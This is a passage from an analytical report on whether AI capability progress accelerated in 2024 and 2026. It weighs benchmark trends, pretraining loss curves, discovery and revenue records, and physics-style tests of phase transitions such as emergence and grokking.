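The September scores show the same pattern. Anthropic's best score rose about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored much higher than the model before it, but over the next seven months the company's best score rose at only about 9 points a year. So training a model to reason did not automatically raise a company's pace to 14 points a year. The "frontier" is the score of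 whichever company is leading, so its slope can change because a faster-improving company takes the lead.

### How the prediction has held up

Epoch AI extended its reasoning trend to January 2027 with a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. It calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter of models around each line. The last record in the data was 162.5, set by Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026.

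Two later records can be compared with the trend. Bogaart and colleagues report a score of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. The trend rose from 165 to 166 that month and the interval ran from about 162 to 172, so Astra was above the trend but well inside the interval. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174. The trend for that day was 167.9 and the top of the interval was 173.9, so the model was almost exactly at the upper limit.

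The comparison can't be more precise than that because Epoch AI made the prediction with its old scoring method and rated Fable 5.2 with the new one. The change moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, which is enough to put Fable 5.2 on either side of the limit. Bogaart and colleagues treat the score as a single data point.

The rescoring is much too small to erase the 2024 break. To raise the non-reasoning slope from 6 to 14 points a year, it would have had to lower GPT-4 by more than 7 points and raise GPT-4.5 by as much, with the models between them shifting in proportion. After the change, Bogaart and colleagues still described progress as faster since late 2024. Tim H found that the index depends on how Epoch AI handles perfect scores, but this is more likely to matter for the newest models than for those of 2023 and 2024.

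### The S-curve hypothesis

All the shapes discussed so far keep rising. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) proposed in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's time horizons instead follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off. Their data ended with GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025.

Their simplest version is one S-curve:

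*h* = γ · σ(δ₁*d* + δ₂)

Here *h* is the horizon, *d* is the release date, σ is the logistic function used in the ECI, and γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where σ equals one half. METR had considered such a curve and put the inflection point far in the future, but Ge and colleagues put it on 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

That date implies a ceiling, since the curve is exactly halfway up at its inflection. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original task suite that August. If the curve was at about two hours in June, it would have to level off at about four. The single S-curve failed almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a very wide interval whose lower end, 5.3 hours, was still above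 the ceiling.

The S-curve had looked good because of how Ge and colleagues scored it. They fitted and compared curves by squared error in the horizon itself, so a 20% miss on a 160-minute horizon counts almost 900 times as much as a 20% miss on GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. By that measure, the typical error was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and about 18 for METR's exponential. But METR had fitted its curve to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives equal weight to equal percentage errors. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair for this reason. They also tested every curve on the same 15 models they had used to fit it.

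Their second version is more interesting, because it gives a possible reason for a break:

*h* = γ₁ · *b*(*d*) · (1 + γ₂ · *r*(*d*))

The base model's ability *b* and the contribution of reasoning *r* each follow an S-curve. Because *r* is zero for models that don't reason, the first reasoning models can produce a jump, and rapid growth in *r* can then make the overall trend steeper. Up to this point, this account is much the same as Epoch AI's reasoning split.

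They differ in what happens next. Suppose γ₂ is 20 and the base model has stopped improving. As *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the multiplier in parentheses goes from 3 to 11, so horizons grow 3.7-fold. Over the next period of equal length, *r* rises to 0.9, but horizons grow only 1.7-fold, and they can grow little after that. Ge and colleagues estimated that base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its inflection point on 6 June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened.

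They also proved a general result about several S-curves multiplied together. Growth is exponential before the first inflection, continues at a falling rate as each component levels off, and stops after the last. This simplified version can't explain an acceleration in 2024, however. The percentage growth rate of a single S-curve only ever falls, and the growth rate of a product is the sum of its components' rates, so it can only fall too. The fitted model can speed up only because of the "1 +" in front of the reasoning term, which lets a new technology start out making almost no difference.

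For a while in the summer of 2026, the ECI seemed like it might be following the forecast. Claude Fable 5 set its record three days after the predicted inflection, and none of the models Epoch AI listed over the next two months beat it. Then Astra scored 169 and Fable 5.2 scored 174. At the original rate of about 5 ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, the rise from June to November corresponds to slightly more than two doublings in five months. That conversion is rough, and we can't check it directly against METR's horizons because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but a plateau beginning in July would have produced almost no gain.

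Ge and colleagues forecast a plateau but also considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their forecast assumed no new breakthrough as large as reasoning. Someone could keep the hypothesis by adding a third S-curve for whatever has driven progress since the summer. To make that version testable, they would have to name the new component and estimate its inflection point before the next models are released.

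## Checking the change against evidence other than benchmarks

The tests so far all use benchmark scores, so a flaw shared by the ECI and METR's time horizon could have produced the 2024 bend. Records of AI progress that don't depend on benchmark questions include companies' measurements of how well their models predict text, researchers' published discoveries, and customers' spending on AI services.

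| Record | Around 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Nearly flat | Falls about seven times as fast as before |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | Keeps falling | Falls somewhat faster |
| Software vulnerabilities found | No comparison available | Sharp rise |
| Open mathematical problems solved | Possible rise on one list | Sharp rise, mostly since September |
| Records for optimized programs and algorithms | No clear change | No clear change up to August |
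| Revenue of AI companies | No earlier year to compare | Faster growth |

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

To calculate pretraining loss, developers give a base model text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability *p* to each token (a fragment of text) that actually comes next, and the loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the loss falls by 0.1, the typical probability of the correct token has risen by about a tenth.

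Companies rarely publish these figures, but *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives them for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki argues that AI progress depends mainly on training better predictors, and that most other methods only harness the intelligence this training produces.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the loss series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because METR gets anything from four to ten depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

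The loss did not start to fall faster in 2024. It barely changed between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ECI scores, by contrast, rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

A comparison of two models shows the same thing without a trend line. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's September 2026 scores put them 18 points apart instead of 22. Either gap equals two to three years of progress at the pace before April 2024, but OpenAI released the models eleven months apart. Better text prediction can't explain the difference, so the gain must have come from later training (mostly reinforcement learning, in Lorica's view) or from the extra computation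 o3 uses to answer.

This also helps explain the argument over a "wall" in late 2024. Lovely had suggested that one way of building models might be stalling while another took over, and OpenAI's figures fit that description. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took these figures as confirmation that pretraining still works. That is true of 2026, but the three years before look very much like a plateau.

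### Could the flat stretch be a measurement error?

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer divided a file into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total of 800. If the new one divides the same file into 960 longer tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well as before, the total stays at 800 but the average rises to 800 / 960, or 0.83. This apparent increase of 0.03 would hide about a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

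GPT-4o came out in May 2024, a month after the best-fitting break in the ECI, so the tokenizer changed at about the same time as the break. The new tokenizer could have hidden an improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But it can't explain why GPT-4o and o3 had such similar losses, because both came after the change.

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve may be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI acknowledges using only a small amount of test data. Because every model predicted the same sample of code, chance in choosing that sample should affect the trend less than it affects any single score. A narrow sample could still mislead. For example, if models trained in 2026 saw much more code in the style of OpenAI's recent work, they would improve faster on this sample than on other text.

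A more basic limitation of the flat loss is that it doesn't show whether the gains in 2024 extended beyond benchmarks. We would expect the ECI to bend while the loss stayed flat if training after pretraining had made models much more capable, but also if developers had merely got better at the kinds of question in benchmarks. OpenAI's figures do count against a sudden improvement in pretraining as the explanation.

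### The break of 2026

The pattern reversed in 2026. The loss began to fall much faster, but Techkoll reports that METR found no break at the corresponding time in either the ECI or the METR Capability Index. METR had thought such a break plausible because a model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of its intelligence.

On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Models differ in their loss and in how well they use additional output, such as a longer chain of reasoning. Getting better at using output can raise benchmark scores even when the loss hardly changes, and both indices allow as much output as is useful. METR thinks the balance between progress from lower loss and progress from better use of output has shifted over time at OpenAI.

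Suppose, for illustration, that an index rises 14 points a year throughout. If better base models contributed 2 of those points before 2026 and 9 afterward, better use of output must have contributed 12 before and 5 afterward. The second source has to slow down at about the same time as the first speeds up, and by about the same amount. That would be a striking coincidence if the two were independent, but it is less surprising if they compete for the same researchers and computing power.

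*gw's Shortform* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw, attributes the break itself to OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, which dates from around March 2026, close to METR's breakpoint, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so OpenAI could have fit in a few overlapping runs, each larger than the last, using computing power it had accumulated but not yet used. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

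GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, gives this account some support. According to Mowshowitz, it had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026. OpenAI had therefore already trained a base model that good, then went back to weaker ones. If METR had kept only the models that set a new record, as Epoch AI does for the ECI frontier, part of the drop in 2026 would disappear, because that part was only a return to GPT-4.5's level.

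A steady trend should not steepen like this. Researchers often describe loss with a scaling law of the form

loss = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−α)

where *C* is training compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and *A* and α are constants. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the removable part shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. A fall that becomes seven times as fast needs another cause, such as a burst of compute, better training methods or help from AI itself. Catching up after a delay could involve the first two.

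The accounts lead to different predictions for 2027. If we extend METR's line to November 2026, the loss fell by about 0.09 in the four years before the break and 0.12 in the nine months after it, an average of about 0.043 a year over the whole period. On gw's account, the break is a one-time jump spread over several releases, so the loss should soon return to falling at roughly that average rate or more slowly. If better methods or AI assistance have permanently raised the pace, the loss could keep falling by around 0.156 a year. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the fast phase had not obviously ended by then.

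### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve begins with Claude 1 in 2023 and, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than the others and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2.

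Techkoll reports METR's reading of the curve. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before then. The companies used different test data, so neither their loss levels nor the sizes of the falls are directly comparable.

The difference before 2026 suggests that the long flat stretch was specific to OpenAI, as gw's account requires. But Anthropic had no similar stall to recover from, so catching up doesn't explain why its loss fell faster too. Very large training runs may not explain it either. 机器之心 quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations each, often far less. Without the same figure for earlier models, we can't tell how much of the faster fall came from better methods and how much from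 more computation.

The two companies' histories also fit what nostalgebraist found in the ECI. In 2024, OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster while its loss stayed flat, and Anthropic's scores did not speed up even though its loss kept falling. The index's faster rise that year therefore did not require faster progress in pretraining.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Kaplan observed large-scale reinforcement learning raising the ECI a great deal while barely changing the loss.

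### Discoveries

If AI became better at real work, its users should discover more. In its August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR looked for such an increase in public records of software vulnerabilities, mathematical results and optimized programs. METR highlighted January 2026 as a date when an effect might become visible. AI agents collected and analyzed the data. METR's researchers checked the results but expect some mistakes remain.

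The clearest change was in vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The multiples below assume each project continues at the same pace for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Found in 2025 | Found in 2026 | Up to | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Marked as AI discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 | 24 June | 8.3x | 42% |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 | 5 August | 11x | 46% |
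| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August | 2.8x | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August | 2.5x | 1.3% |

Discoveries credited to AI account for little of the increase at Firefox and Microsoft. Without them, Firefox's pace of discovery would still be about 2.5 times that of 2025. Perhaps many people used AI without reporting it, or fear of AI attacks made everyone search harder. Spending certainly rose; in April, Anthropic announced it would donate up to $100 million of access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. The number of discoveries can therefore jump because people use a model more, even if the model improved gradually.

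More discoveries also don't necessarily mean an equal increase in serious vulnerabilities. The number of cURL vulnerabilities above the lowest severity rose from 2 to 14, but only 3 of those 14 carry an AI mark. The security company VulnCheck reported 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited. That gap may shrink, because attackers often start exploiting a vulnerability months or years after someone discloses it.

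### Mathematics before and after August

METR concluded in August that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated, but it found the change hard to measure. Mathematicians posted 743 new combinatorics papers online in July 2026, compared with a monthly average of 368 in 2025. These figures measure how many papers mathematicians post, which may have little to do with how much they discover.

Lists of open problems drawn up in advance are a better test, because nobody can choose the problems to suit the results. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100. From 2019 to 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of them, or just under two a year. In the eight months after Green's revision of December 2025, people and AI systems settled two more and half of a third. Even if we count the half as a whole, there would be about a 13% chance of three or more solutions in eight months at the old rate,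 so this list alone is weak evidence of a change.

The only possible sign of a break in 2024 comes from the hundreds of unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind. METR's reconstruction shows solutions speeding up in 2024 and again in 2026, when many of the new ones came from AI. METR has no good explanation for the 2024 rise and could not tell whether AI contributed to it. The dates are also unreliable, because METR took them from the publication years of papers cited on a website that warns against using them this way. The website may also have drawn more mathematicians to the problems.

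Results since August have made METR's cautious conclusion out of date. At the time of the study, only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, had been solved. In September, OpenAI's agents solved a second by proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In November, AI helped prove a third, the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP from both Anthropic and OpenAI. This central conjecture about the limits of computation had been open since the late 1970s.

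A sudden run of solutions like this doesn't require a sudden change in the models. Suppose each problem in a group of open problems has a difficulty of 170 on the ECI scale, and the chance of solving it follows the index's usual curve with a slope of 0.2. The rise of about 14 points from GPT-4o to o1 in 2024 would increase that chance from 0.03% to 0.5%, which nobody would notice. A similar rise from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra would increase it from 5% to 45%. This is the usefulness threshold described at the start of the report. Under these assumptions, the lack of famous AI proofs in 2024 is no evidence against an acceleration that year, and the run of them in 2026 is no evidence of another one.

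### Why optimizations look different

METR found no clear acceleration in seven public records of optimization. The chess program Stockfish gained about 50 Elo points a year from 2013 to 2026, with no sign that the rate changed. By July 2026, only one change to its main code was credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster. In a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants have cut the time about 700-fold since 2019, but the five contributions credited to AI account for little of that reduction. But progress in the competition became more regular after September 2025, and METR can't rule out that some entrants used AI without crediting it.

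The result puzzled METR, because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI method improved the best known solutions to all five optimization problems they tried. METR suggests this may be because people spend less on searching for optimizations, the problems suit AI less well, or the records are too poor to show a change.

Companies may also keep their best improvements secret. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had managed a training process that made the company's models generate text over 15% more efficiently, a gain that would not appear in the results of any public contest. Rapid improvement in unpublished methods could explain the faster fall in both companies' pretraining loss, but so could more computation.

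Theoretical computer science has also advanced since August. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), in October OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply very large numbers in slightly fewer steps than most experts had thought possible. None of METR's seven records covers that problem.

### Revenue and market share

Todd calls revenue his favorite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Customers keep paying only if they find AI useful. Prices can still differ from the value customers receive, and Todd expects competition to keep prices below that value.

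By Todd's figures, the combined revenue of the leading companies has grown faster each year since 2024. A shift in market share can produce that pattern even when no company speeds up, because combined growth is an average of the companies' own growth rates, weighted by their revenue at the start of the year:

combined growth = *s* · *g*₁ + (1 − *s*) · *g*₂

Here *s* is the faster company's share, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the two growth rates. The share *s* rises every year, so the average moves toward *g*₁.

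The table uses assumed constant rates of 10x for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, in line with Todd's estimates. Anthropic's starting share is set so that the table reproduces the real figure for 2024.

| Year | Anthropic's share at the start | Combined growth at constant rates | Todd's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3% | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| 2025 | 9% | 3.6x | 4.7x |
| 2026 | 25% | 4.7x | 8x, annualized |

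The shift in market share would have raised combined growth by about half without any company speeding up, but the real increase was much larger. Constant growth rates of about 12.4x and 2.7x would match all three of Todd's figures, but Anthropic would then have had 55% of the revenue at the start of 2026, and in his article from that spring Todd still treats an Anthropic majority as being in the future. Anthropic's own growth did speed up, to an annualized 81x in the first three months of 2026. Todd doubts this can last, because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many new customers.

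A change in which developer leads can also make the capability frontier rise faster. This does not fully explain the acceleration in the ECI, because OpenAI's own models started to improve faster in 2024.

Revenue can't provide the same check for 2024, because Todd's yearly figures start with that year and there is no earlier growth rate to compare. Adding figures for 2023 might not help much, because ChatGPT was new and its popularity could have multiplied revenue even if the models had stopped improving.

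## Whether the change meets the stricter tests of a phase transition

The pace of progress can change suddenly without a phase transition in the physicist's sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, argues that a phase transition "is not merely a steep curve" and that the term is useful only if someone names a measurable quantity that changes more sharply as the model, its data or its computation grows.

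### What physicists look for

Physicists describe a phase transition with an order parameter and a control parameter, two concepts that *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) takes from a standard physics text. The order parameter is a large-scale quantity that shows which state a system is in, and the control parameter is the condition that drives the system from one state to another. When water boils, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is density. At normal pressure, density falls about 1,600-fold at 100°C, although the forces between the molecules don't change abruptly.

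Boiling is a first-order transition, in which the order parameter jumps. In a second-order transition, the order parameter grows continuously from zero once the control parameter passes a critical value, and random fluctuations become very large near that value. Iron becomes magnetic in this way as it cools below about 770°C. On a graph, the change in iron looks more like a change in slope than a jump in level, so a bent trend line can resemble a second-order transition.

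Physicists also repeat the experiment at several system sizes. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that a true phase transition exists only in the limit of a very large system, because measurable quantities in a finite system normally change smoothly. A steep curve at one size therefore can't show whether the system is approaching a true transition. If the change happens over an ever narrower range of the control parameter as the system grows, it is. If the change stays gradual however large the system gets, physicists call it a smooth crossover.

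The ECI makes a weak order parameter for AI because it was already rising before 2024 and is itself the metric being explained. *From Approximation to Emergence* finds an order parameter most convincing when it is separate from the metric being explained, such as a change inside the network that comes before the test score rises. For reasoning models, one candidate might be how often a model notices and corrects its own mistakes. The control parameter could be the amount of reinforcement learning, and the system's size could be the size of the model. But OpenAI's results for o1 improved smoothly with more reinforcement learning, with no sign of a threshold.

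### Why calendar time is a poor control parameter

A graph of the frontier uses release dates in place of a control parameter. Nobody can vary the date alone, because computing power, data, methods and spending all change with it.

Suppose capability rises by 5 points each time training compute grows tenfold. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, capability rises by about 3 points a year. If companies then increase compute 20-fold a year, capability rises by about 6.5 points a year. The trend over time bends sharply, but a graph of capability against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, is still a straight line.

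Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar problem in estimates of how quickly training methods improve. They compared the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The same invention therefore saves more compute as training runs get larger, and its growing benefits can be mistaken for a series of new discoveries.

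They estimate that two changes with this property account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolated from small networks and did not study 2024. Still, their result shows how an apparent trend over time can be a trend in compute.

### A paper that applies the term to the 2024 break

In *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) argue that AI alternates between long quiet periods and rapid phase transitions, as some biologists believe species do. They cite the near doubling of the ECI's growth rate in April 2024 as independent evidence.

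Their formal definition, however, concerns which AI systems people use. If *p*ᵢ is the share of all use that goes to a particular system in a particular setting, the entropy of the distribution is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

*H* is zero if everyone uses the same system in the same setting, and it rises as use spreads across systems and settings. A phase transition occurs when *H* rises faster than a critical rate. Baciak and colleagues don't give a value for that rate, leaving it to future work, so readers can't check whether any date qualifies.

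The definition would also miss some dramatic changes. If one system has 90% of use and its rival has 10%, *H* is 0.33, and it stays 0.33 if they trade places overnight. If a new product wins over nearly everyone, *H* falls, so even a very fast takeover wouldn't count.

The ECI measures what models can do, so it could bend while *H* stayed the same. A burst of progress between two quiet periods would also appear on the index as a jump in level, but the faster growth continued for at least two years. April 2024 falls within one of the paper's epochs, which runs from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to o1's in September 2024. Baciak and colleagues propose a way to divide up the history of AI, but they don't test for a phase transition in the physical sense.

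### Abilities that appear with scale

Researchers have more control when they study individual models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It described the appearance of such an ability as a phase transition and used training compute as the main measure of scale.

On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models improved at about 10^23. On a test of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, but Google's PaLM succeeded with about eight times as much compute. The threshold depends on the model family and the quality of its data, so it isn't a fixed property of the task the way a boiling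 point is a property of water.

Wei and colleagues also noticed that on six tasks, the models assigned steadily higher probabilities to the correct answers even while their scores stayed near chance. The next year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring method had created the apparent jumps. Suppose a task takes *L* steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, then

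accuracy = *p*^*L*

For 50 steps, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Accuracy on the whole task | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 10 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 95% | 7.7% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 |

On a 50-step task, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% raises accuracy on the whole task from 0.5% to 60%. Small tests exaggerate this jump. A model with 0.5% accuracy has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so a weak ability can look absent.

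Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, and the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but added more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that researchers had labeled emergent appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also made abilities appear to emerge in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images in a row correctly.

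Many of the tests that reasoning models did well on in 2024 have this all-or-nothing form. A competition math problem takes many steps, and one mistake can ruin the answer. Steadily improving reliability could therefore have produced some of that year's jumps on individual benchmarks. It explains the bend in the ECI less well, because the ECI fits a separate S-shaped curve to each benchmark, and a smooth change of scale can't create a sharp bend.

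### Replies to the metric argument

Smooth metrics can hide real changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticizes the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used for multiple-choice questions. The score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that always gives the first option 100% scores 1.5 on average if the correct answers are evenly distributed. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, even though neither model's probabilities depend on the question.

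Counting wrong digits has a similar weakness. If the correct sum is 5,000, an answer of 4,999 has four wrong digits, while 9,000 has only one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore doubts that such a metric reflects reasoning, and it rejects the claim that the emergent abilities "evaporate".

The 2024 paper proposes pretraining loss as the control parameter. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes its conclusion that abilities emerge when the loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point still appears when continuous metrics are used. If that is right, emergence can't explain the gains from GPT-4o to o3, because the two models had roughly the same pretraining loss.

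Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many copies of the same networks on addition, each with a different random seed, and tested them on longer sums. At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one good and one poor. For a single seed, performance may improve steadily or leap suddenly as size increases, depending on when the network moves from one cluster to the other. This supports the view that some leaps are real, but their timing depends partly on chance, and a company that trains one very large model sees the result of only one seed.

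Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported cases of emergence appear to be artifacts, not that emergence is impossible. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as still contested.

### Transitions during training

Some sudden changes during training come with a visible change inside the network. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 models as they trained. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. If "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, for example, a model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

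To measure how well a model uses earlier text, Olsson and colleagues compared its loss on the 500th token of a passage with its loss on the 50th. The difference was under 0.15 early in training and rose to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. This means the typical probability the model gave the correct token at the 500th position rose from at most 1.16 times that at the 50th to about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same period.

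Olsson and colleagues then tested whether the heads caused the improvement. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads and don't show the improvement, but they did after a small design change that made the heads possible. Removing the heads from small models that had only attention layers eliminated almost all of the benefit those models got from earlier text. The evidence for large models is only correlational, and the researchers had as few as 15 training snapshots per model.

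Later experiments on simpler tasks also support the link. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that loss fell suddenly when the heads formed. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small model to 19 quantities and found that three of them, which together make up an induction head, were enough to reproduce the fall.

The formation of induction heads has a control parameter (the amount of training) and an order parameter separate from the loss. Olsson and colleagues called it a "phase change", "perhaps analogous to e.g. ice melting", but they didn't show that the change becomes sharper in larger models.

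The most complete test concerns grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns to solve new ones. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to add numbers on a clock with *p* hours. On a 13-hour clock, 9 + 7 = 3.

They used *p* as the size of the system and the fraction of all possible sums included in training as the control parameter. Their order parameter, *m*, measures how strongly the network's internal activity is concentrated in its five main patterns. For each of 13 values of *p* and 10 training fractions, they trained 50 networks from different random starting points, or 6,500 in total. They then ran a series of checks, any of which could have counted against a transition:

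- **Sharpening.** As *p* increased, *m* rose over a narrower range of training fractions.
- **A shared crossing point.** For each size, they calculated *U* = 1 − ⟨*m*⁴⟩ / (3⟨*m*²⟩²), where the angle brackets are averages over the 50 networks. At a true transition, the curves of *U* for different sizes should cross at about the same training fraction. They crossed near 0.39. A second experiment, with larger values of *p* and more closely spaced fractions, put the crossing near 0.42 and narrowed the spread of crossings from 0.057 to 0.019.
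- **Growing fluctuations.** Near the crossing, networks with different starting points gave very different results. In a smooth crossover, the peak of this variation would level off as *p* increased. In the second experiment, a curve that keeps growing beat one that levels off by 16.8 points of AIC.

An AIC difference of 16.8 corresponds to a ratio of about 4,400 to 1, compared with 13.5 to 1 for the bent line in Epoch AI's 2025 test. However, the 16.8 figure comes from only six sizes and rules out only one simple form of crossover. Bi and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the transition was first-order or second-order.

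Researchers still disagree about what to vary. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) measures how training updates spread in networks of eight sizes and reports that this measure crosses a critical value when a network starts to generalize. Bi and colleagues object to using network size this way, because a bigger network is a different kind of system rather than a larger sample of the same one. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) instead changes the overall size of a network's weights and measures how this affects the delay before the network generalizes.

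Even a transition that passes demanding tests can come from the measuring procedure. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly fed models their own output at different levels of randomness. The results changed sharply at a critical level and matched a well-known type of transition in physics. But the change appeared in all 19 models tested, across a 70-fold range of scale, and disappeared when the researchers altered the procedure. At low randomness, the procedure drove the text toward endless repetition of one token.

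No comparable experiment exists for the 2024 break, because nobody can rerun 2024 with a smaller AI industry and check whether the break would be less sharp.

### How many years of progress arrived at once

In everyday use, "phase transition" often just means a large, sudden gain. AI Impacts, a research group, developed a measure for this while studying the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a discontinuity as

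(new record − last record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the last record

In an example from AI Impacts, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. At that rate, reaching the new record of 800 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one robust only if the record clearly departs from an established trend.

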